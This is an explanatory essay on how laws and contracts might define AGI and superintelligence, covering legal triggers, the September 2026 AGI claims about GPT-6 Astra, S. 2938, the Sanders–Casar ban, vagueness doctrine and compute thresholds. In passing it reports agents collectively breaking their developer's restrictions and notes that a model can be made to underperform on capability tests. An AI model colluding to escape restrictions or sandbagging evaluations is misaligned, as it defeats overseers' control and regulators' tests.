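# Defining Artificial General Intelligence in Law: Who Decides That a Threshold Has Been Crossed

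## What does it mean for a law or contract to depend on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have argued for years over the exact definition and have not settled on one, but people have begun to write AGI and related ideas into contracts and bills. A contract can change what one company owes another once AGI exists, and a bill can restrict the building of "superintelligence". Somebody then has to decide whether a particular system has reached the specified level.

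A clause of this kind is a legal trigger, meaning a condition in a law, contract or policy that brings a stated consequence into force once it is met. A pension, for example, starts at a certain age, and people rarely dispute whether a claimant has reached it. It is harder to settle whether AGI has been reached. In September 2026, two prominent technology executives announced that it had, but the organisation behind one of the most impressive test results for the system they were referring to declined to agree.

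### The four parts of a trigger

Drink-driving law shows how a trigger works. In most US states, it is an offence to drive with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The defined category is drivers at or above that limit, and a breath or blood test supplies the measurement. The determination is the official finding that a particular driver was in that category at the time. A police officer makes it provisionally at the roadside, and a court makes it finally if the driver contests the charge. The consequence that follows may be a fine, a suspended licence or jail.

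The law works badly if any of these is missing. If a statute only forbids driving "while intoxicated", officers have to testify about slurred speech, and defence lawyers can dispute it. A limit cannot be enforced if nobody has the power to test drivers.

The alcohol figure is also a measurable proxy for unfitness to drive, which is what legislators care about. It is imperfect, since some people drive badly at 0.05 and others passably at 0.09. Legislators accept those errors because two laboratories testing the same blood will get nearly the same number, and because the driver does not run the test.

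A trigger for advanced AI needs the same four parts, and the first difficulty is defining the category. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation that has published a handbook of legal definitions of AI, finds that drafters repeatedly struggle to write a definition that developers cannot easily evade and that excludes ordinary software. Some technology laws avoid this problem by counting something. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, identifies very large online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users, so nobody has to decide whether a platform is "powerful".

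*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a statutory definition sets both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. An agency with power over "AGI" would have no power under that law over a dangerous system that fell short of the definition. The review calls it "governance misspecification" when legislators regulate through a proxy that does not track their goal, or stops tracking it as technology changes. Its example is the US export control on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials first set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second and had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary computers caught up.

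### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Four terms recur in AI triggers, and they differ in how much judgement they demand.

AGI means roughly human-level ability across domains, while researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI well beyond human ability. Some US bills, however, define superintelligence so that human-level ability is enough, and their restrictions would apply much earlier than the word suggests. Legislators are free to do this, and statutory definitions often extend or narrow a term's everyday meaning. A reader who skips the definitions clause can therefore badly misjudge what a bill covers.

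A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most US legal texts define it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common legal threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses the term "frontier model", and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies on the related term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers coined in 2021.

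In principle, an inspector could use the developer's records to work out how much compute went into training a model, without running it. AGI and superintelligence are claims about what a system can do, so somebody has to choose the tasks, run the tests and decide how good is good enough. A capability threshold falls between the two. It is a specific ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping to make a weapon, at which a policy requires extra safeguards. Applying it still takes testing and judgement, but the testers know which ability to test for.

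### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

Several bodies can share the decision. A trigger authority sets the threshold, or starts the process by finding that a system may have crossed it. A review authority tests the evidence and confirms or rejects that finding. A consequence authority decides what follows, such as a restriction, a fine or a ban. In drink-driving cases, the legislature sets the limit, a police officer starts the case, and a court weighs the evidence. In many US states, the motor-vehicle agency can suspend the driver's licence.

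European AI law already has a version of this split. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models itself on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). An alert from its scientific panel or inadequate documentation from the developer can trigger an evaluation.

Self-review occurs when a developer decides whether its own system has crossed a threshold that binds the developer, and it creates a conflict of interest. A person has a conflict of interest, even if she is honest, when others rely on her to judge a question and she stands to gain or lose from the answer. An accountant who audits her brother's firm may be scrupulous, but outsiders cannot tell whether she approved the accounts on their merits or as a favour, and she may not be sure herself.

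### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left it to others to decide whether Astra met their own definition of AGI. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he ended by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

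Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and added that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were "coming online next". In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about AGI, using the test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang had answered that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). His September post did not mention that test (Roytburg, 2026).

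The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it the chips it uses to train its models. These interests don't make Huang's claim false, but they make him poorly suited to decide whether AGI has arrived.

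The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined the two statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). It concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or an evidentiary threshold, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The Next Web, however, reads Brockman as relying on the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems generally smarter than humans. Even on that reading, he offered no test, so the Society's criticism largely stands.

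ARC Prize, a foundation that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, was perhaps best placed to judge whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software through which it played. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model his organisation had tested. Yet in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove a system had that ability. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the world.

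### If a law had hung on the word

Suppose Congress had passed a one-line statute in the spring of 2026 requiring a developer whose system reaches AGI to withhold it from the public until a federal agency approves its release. Would OpenAI have broken that law on 3 September?

Astra may have qualified under the charter's phrase and Brockman's reading of it. Nobody could yet say whether it met Fridman's standard. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the question is "a hypothetical" until somebody builds a billion-dollar business with such a model. Another widely cited definition requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, was sure that no system had met it. He described supervising a model for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that model was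 the older GPT-5.6, not Astra. Whether the release is lawful depends on which definition a judge uses.

If the statute did not define AGI, a judge would probably start from the term's ordinary meaning. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* observes that courts in many jurisdictions do this, and their reading of a term may differ from that of specialists. Information Age gives the ordinary meaning of AGI as a system equally as intelligent as humans, but this does not settle whether a particular system qualifies. A prosecutor would quote Brockman to argue that it does, and the defence would quote ARC Prize to argue that it does not.

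The court would also need a date, because duties and penalties run from one. Brockman could not give one in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one, and that the single agreed moment he and his colleagues once expected had not come. And the court would need to know which system it was judging. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, but an internal model more capable than Astra had produced it. The AGI Society rightly cautions against crediting Astra with what another system did.

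The statute would also have changed what people were willing to say, and this may be the most important difficulty for the design of triggers. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who relays the exchange from the technology site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, comments that AGI is now a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. If using the term had obliged OpenAI to hold back its new flagship product, Brockman would very likely have chosen a different word. A conflict of interest can therefore lead a company to declare AGI when that impresses customers and investors, or to deny it when declaring it brings a restriction.

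### Contracts, company policies and public law

Triggers tied to AI ability appear in private contracts, company safety policies and public law, and Astra's release involved all three. Two parties to a contract can agree that a finding about AI ability will change their rights against each other, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in the earlier agreement Brockman was referring to. A developer can also set thresholds for itself and promise safeguards once a model crosses them. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own framework, and limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Finally, a legislature or government can attach official powers or duties to a threshold. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as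 "covered frontier models".

That order makes participation voluntary for developers and gives no agency the power to block a release. Brockman said that the government had looked at Astra beforehand and asked for no changes, but The Next Web pointed out that the release did not need government approval. The only threshold known to have altered the release was written by OpenAI, which also decided whether Astra had crossed it.

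## Why is AGI hard to define in a statute?

To repair the one-line statute imagined above, a legislature would have to define AGI. Its drafters would probably start with the research literature, where the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another.

### Five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the best-known definitions by what each one counts, and finds five kinds.

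The simplest kind of definition counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Anyone who says that a chatbot already writes and codes better than the average person is relying on this definition. It is practical, since further conditions can seem pedantic if software produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs. But the person claiming that a system is AGI also picks the tasks, and can pick those the system does well.

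OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI by paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than The Next Web's paraphrase, systems generally smarter than humans. The Charter's definition covers something the public cares about, but it mixes ability with cost, since an employer may replace a worker with a machine that thinks less well and costs far less. Small changes in economic wording also move the threshold a long way, even between descriptions that many readers would take for the same event. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

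Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades a system's performance on a scale from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and grades its breadth separately. It sets no single threshold for AGI. It classed the frontier language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and reserved "Competent AGI" for roughly what earlier writers had meant by AGI. A statute that borrowed the framework would also have to specify a level as its threshold.

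In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, the standard that Halperin was sure no system had met. They test ten areas of ability drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human mental abilities behind many modern IQ tests. The systems they tested had a "jagged" profile, with strong results on knowledge and very weak ones on storing long-term memories. However, psychologists validated these tests on people, and a test of human memory may measure something else in a machine.

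François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI benchmark, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do things it was not prepared for, and rejects performance as the measure. A system that had memorised the answers to every professional exam would score very well on a count of the tasks it can do, but could still do badly by that standard. Critics reply that the ARC-AGI benchmarks use one family of abstract puzzles and may only measure skill at those puzzles.

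Better evidence will not necessarily reconcile these definitions. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Supporters and critics largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People use such a term to judge as well as to describe, so competent speakers can keep disagreeing about it even when they know all the facts.

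### One claim, five verdicts

Aguilera Briones then examined under all five kinds the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The claim is a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, so no particular person is on record as making it.

Before judging the claim, Aguilera Briones scored an example of each kind of definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

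- Operationalizability: could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
- Generality: does it demand breadth across different domains, which the claimant cannot choose after seeing the results, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
- Explicitness on autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
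- Reference standard: does it specify precisely what the system has to match? The median adult and the domain expert set very different bars.
- Procedural stability: would the same rule give comparable results years later?

| Kind of definition | Operationalizability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough and the system wins on them |
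| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced labour widely |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric parity | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, the profile had serious gaps |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles |

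The claim can fully succeed only under the definition with the lowest scores. It compares the machine with a well-educated adult, but only on selected tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the machine to match that adult across the whole profile of abilities, which the systems of 2025 did not do.

A defender of the claim can reply that the demanding definitions are absurdly strict, and that a machine able to do most of an educated adult's job should not also have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones concedes that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition should govern, which testing the machine again would not settle.

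The scores warrant caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and calls the result a plausibility argument that other evaluators have yet to check. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not apply to the models of September 2026.

The scores also depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones graded each definition on how well it would let independent judges reach the same verdict, but accepts that one meant to trigger protective action early could reasonably tolerate false alarms. Legislators who want to ban a dangerous technology have reason to want both early action and, if violators can be sent to prison, a line that judges can apply consistently.

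### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly such verdicts can become outdated. The 24% in the table comes from ARC-AGI-2. Astra received two different scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, on the same day because the tests used different harnesses, the software that presents each game to the model and sends back its moves. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

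If a statute defined AGI as a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have qualified on the day of its release with one harness (the software wrapped around a model) but not with the standard one. A drafter could fix this by naming a harness, but would first have to decide whether the law applies to the model alone or to the model plus the best software anyone can wrap around it. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is arguably more relevant for judging danger, because a determined user would look for the better harness.

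ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI creates a harder problem. Aguilera Briones rated skill acquisition as highly testable because the benchmark has fixed tasks and fixed conditions for success. But if even a near-perfect score does not establish AGI, the benchmark can only rule AGI out, and a court deciding whether to convict a developer would need a test that can confirm it.

### What S. 2938 requires

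Legislators can define AGI without waiting for researchers to agree on a meaning, but they still have to choose which humans to compare a system with, on which tasks, and on how many of them. Two recent proposals in Congress do this for "artificial superintelligence", with mixed success.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025, as S. 2938. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

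- It can enable a device or software to work effectively on its own for "long stretches of time", pursuing broad goals in open-ended settings.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

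A system must meet all three conditions, so the definition would exclude a highly capable model that only answers questions and an agent that can work without stopping but is worse than people at most things. To meet the condition on human performance, however, a system only has to match people, so a court could find it met at "competent" on DeepMind's scale, three levels below "superhuman".

The wording is ambiguous. "Long stretches of time" could mean an afternoon or a year. "Most domains or tasks" could be counted by domain or by task, and the two counts can give different answers. Suppose a model does 60% of the tasks in law, medicine, accounting and every other field as well as people do, and fails at the rest. It matches humans at most tasks, but it cannot do all the work in any field. Because the definition says "or", a prosecutor could choose whichever count suits the case.

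The self-modification condition is loose because it uses "potentially" and "could plausibly" in the same sentence, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a system had ever rewritten itself. It is also oddly narrow, because a system can escape control without rewriting itself. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it emerged in July 2026 that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Nothing in that account shows the agents changing their own functions. It is also unclear whether the condition's closing words about unprecedented risks merely describe what self-modification would involve or add a further element that somebody has to prove.

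These doubts have little practical effect for now, because S. 2938 attaches no penalty to superintelligence. The bill would fine developers of models above a training-compute threshold at least $1 million a day if they refuse to join a federal testing programme or deploy without taking part. The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme tests for. As of June 2026, the bill had also seen no action since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

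### Two versions of the Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to send people to prison for building superintelligence, which makes their definition much more consequential. The definition changed during September 2026, causing some of the confusion in press accounts.

The sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligent AI announced its introduction on 23 September, in a release that linked to the full text and survives in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September, but on that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders spoke of "forthcoming legislation" and offered only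 a summary. Like S. 2938, the bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

The early summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence by two tests, either of which was enough. A system qualified if it could, as it stood or after easy modification, "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualified if it could plan and carry out a takeover that left humanity without power, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

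The human comparison in that summary is a task-performance definition, the kind that Aguilera Briones scored lowest. It doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and "a broad range" is weaker than "most", which at least means more than half. If the comparison is with an average adult, a chatbot that translates, summarises, drafts contracts and writes code arguably qualifies already. The summary had no autonomy condition that would exclude it.

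Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra and Brockman said it might qualify as AGI. If it did, it was also superintelligence under the summary, which required only parity with humans. A prosecutor could list its hacking ability, its success at unfamiliar games and whatever else it does well, and call that a broad range. The defence would answer with a list of failures. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because the summary didn't specify which abilities count.

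If a developer lost that argument, the summary provided for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of the system.

By 23 September the sponsors had tightened the wording. Their release that day describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so matching it is no longer enough. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports the same two changes from the bill text, with "domains or tasks" in place of "domains". The release also refers to "overthrowing the federal government" and drops the word "undermining", which might have covered a program that produces political disinformation. It adds the ability to destroy humanity to the ability to disempower it.

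These are improvements, and S. 2938 is now the only one of the two bills whose human comparison can be met by matching human ability. Even so, a system slightly better than people in just over half of all domains would meet the Sanders–Casar test, and few researchers would call that superintelligence. The published descriptions also don't specify which humans to use for the comparison. A model that exceeds the median adult in most domains may fall well short of the best specialist in each.

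### What counts as an easy modification?

Both S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September cover systems that someone could easily turn into superintelligence. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could switch off one ability, declare the system lawful and switch it back on for favoured customers. Federal firearms law similarly defines a machine gun to include a weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire. Courts have applied that phrase by asking how much time, skill, equipment and money the restoration would take.

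A gunsmith can answer those questions about a rifle, but they are harder to answer about Astra. The easiest modification is a new harness, which raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 percentage points without any change to the model. Under S. 2938 this might not even count as a modification, since the bill's test is what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do, and a harness is software. OpenAI could also lift the restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities. It has already done so for its trusted testers, so the step is presumably easy for OpenAI, though not for an outsider.

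Further training is the difficult case. It can cost a great deal of money, but frontier developers have the staff and chips for it and do it routinely. If a court counted it as easy, almost any frontier model might qualify as superintelligence because of what its developer could turn it into with more training. But excluding it would let a developer stop training just short of the threshold and finish later. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it is also unclear whose skill matters, because a change that most users can't make may take a specialist an afternoon. A drafter could set a limit in hours or dollars, but neither text did.

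### The case for a broad ban

The sponsors have a reason for wanting broad coverage. Sanders argued, according to Roll Call, that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build something more advanced is irresponsible. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His office also cites earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar objects that companies make voluntary commitments based on how much risk they are willing to accept, which he said no other industry is allowed to do.

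Some people inside the companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If he is right about the stakes, a definition that catches a few harmless systems is worth accepting.

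Critics have mostly attacked the ban itself rather than its wording. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win, so the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. A later Congress could still reuse its definition, however, and the argument for accepting false alarms is much weaker when a false alarm can send an engineer to prison.

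### Fair notice when the penalty is prison

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which courts have drawn from this rule, they strike down a criminal statute if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The AI bills raise both concerns. An engineer at a frontier company needs to know before a project starts whether it would be a crime, and a prosecutor with a grudge against one company should not be free to choose the tasks on which to compare its model with people.

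The vagueness doctrine doesn't demand mathematical precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen convicted under antitrust law argued that nobody could know in advance when a restraint of trade became unlawful. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that a person's fate under the law often depends on correctly judging a matter of degree. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice and may be able to ask a regulator what a rule means. They do the same for crimes that require the defendant to have known what he was doing. AI developers employ many lawyers, and the department that Sanders and Casar propose could publish rules on which systems count.

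*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests how vague a statute can be before courts strike it down. The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine how each crime is ordinarily committed and estimate how dangerous that would be. The Court did not generally object to phrases such as "substantial risk" when jurors apply them to what a defendant actually did.

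On that reasoning, the human comparison is the safer part of the Sanders–Casar definition. Jurors would have a real system and real test results to consider, even if they disagreed about which tests mattered. But to decide whether a system has "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity, they would have to imagine a takeover that nobody has attempted and estimate whether it would succeed. To apply "can easily be modified," they would have to judge a machine that nobody has yet built. Both phrases look vulnerable under *Johnson*, although a court might uphold the modification clause by applying the firearms approach.

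The developer of a machine that plainly outperforms everyone at everything could hardly claim to lack notice that the statute applied. Astra is a harder case because its maker's president has said it could qualify as AGI, while the organisation that tested it declines to call it that. An engineer could have worked on Astra in good faith without knowing which of them a jury would believe.

### A test that works before the harm

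A ban on superintelligence must also be enforceable before the system does anything terrible. Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, criticises proposals that define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that if only the outcome can prove that a system was covered by the ban, the rule cannot be applied until after extinction, when no one would be left to enforce it.

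She accepts that courts handle vague definitions all the time, but argues that society can absorb their mistakes. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter commits a serious injustice, but civilisation survives. Companies are also expert at exploiting vague definitions. Multinationals arrange their taxes right up to the line between avoidance and evasion, and she roughly estimates that they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. A ban on AGI that developers could avoid to the same extent would be worthless.

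Hernandez proposes prohibiting what comes before a catastrophe. European data-protection law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Her main model is nuclear arms control, which relies on specific quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, she suggests thresholds for autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, though only as illustrations.

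The diagnosis is sound, but the nuclear comparison makes the remedy look better than it is. International inspectors use her plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material would matter, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, so neither is strictly a ban. More importantly, an inspector can weigh plutonium, but nobody has a comparable way to measure systematic deception, and each of her AI thresholds would need its own definition.

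The Sanders–Casar definition partly addresses her objection because it depends on what a system can do, so a prosecutor need not wait for a disaster. The threat of prison and dissolution also addresses her fear that companies would treat fines as a business expense. But nobody can safely run a full test of whether a machine can disempower humanity, so the evidence would have to come from lesser abilities. The ban on development also creates a timing problem. A developer can forecast a model's abilities but can't measure them until at least some of the training is complete, and by then may already have committed the crime.

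The bill also contains something close to Hernandez's thresholds. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. Evaluators can begin to test for weapons help by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. The deception criterion is much too broad, because it would cover a poker program that bluffs.

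Hernandez predicted that policymakers left to define the danger themselves would use whatever is easiest to measure, which she guessed would be training compute. Both bills use compute for the duties that would take effect soonest. The testing requirement and daily fines in S. 2938 apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Sanders–Casar pause would begin at 10^25.

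## Can training compute or benchmarks stand in for AGI?

Drafters use proxies such as training compute because an inspector can check the figure against the developer's records, and a judge does not have to choose between rival experts.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that developers estimate training compute before they begin, because training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computing took place without seeing the model's design or data. Tests of ability can't be run until training is under way, and they don't offer the same outside check.

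Drafters have used or considered five proxies, and each can err by catching harmless models or by missing dangerous ones.

| Proxy | What it measures | Who holds the data | How a developer could stay below the line | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to build the model | The developer and its cloud provider | Copy the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one | A very large but mediocre model | A small, efficient model |
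| Benchmark score | Success on a fixed set of tasks | Whoever runs the test, often the developer | Make the model underperform | A model drilled on that test | An able model with a poor harness |
| Revenue or spending | The size of the developer or its budget | The company's accountants | Move the work to a separate company | A rich firm with an ordinary model | A well-funded start-up with no sales |
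| Dangerous capability | Performance at, say, hacking | The testers, often the developer's staff | Choose weak tests or make the model underperform | A model that succeeds only in artificial conditions | An ability that no tester drew out |
| Comparison with existing models | Rank against the leaders | Each rival, for its own models | Dispute which models and tests to compare | A leading model that is harmless | A dangerous model that newer ones have overtaken |

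### What counts towards the compute total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official rules for adding up training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many language models, it can instead multiply six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). By this second method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

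A training run of 10^26 operations is more than a thousand times larger. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need roughly 526,000 of them to reach 10^26 in that time.

In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. The developer counts the compute for all these stages toward the EU's threshold because they change the model's parameters. It also counts the compute it uses to generate private synthetic data, including the samples it discards.

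The guidelines leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. These omissions can be large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

Distillation is a more serious omission. Developers distil a model by training a smaller "student" to imitate a larger "parent", and the guidelines don't require them to count the compute used to train the parent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That ratio may not hold at the frontier, but if it did, a parent trained with 10^26 operations could produce a student trained with 3 × 10^24, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25. New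 York's legislature originally covered distilled models but removed the clause in March 2026.

Compute thresholds can also miss important changes that other companies make to a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. (The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, however much compute it takes.) *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that lawyers have seen clients' fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found a statistically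 significant gain of about 2% in general performance once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the initial compute, and suggested that US rules count fine-tuning above 15%.

### Why GPT-5 would confuse a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and that re-measuring every variant would be a burden. This was reasonable in 2024, but the later stages of training soon became far more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

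*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first main model in OpenAI's series to use less training compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that new training methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. For example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training might cut pre-training to $20 million without spending more on later training.

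If a legislature had set its compute threshold between the two models, the law would have covered the older and generally weaker one and exempted its successor. Epoch AI did not expect the pattern to last. It thought OpenAI had lacked the time and data to scale up the new methods, and that the next generation would again need more compute. But a drafter can't rely on every new generation using more training compute than the last.

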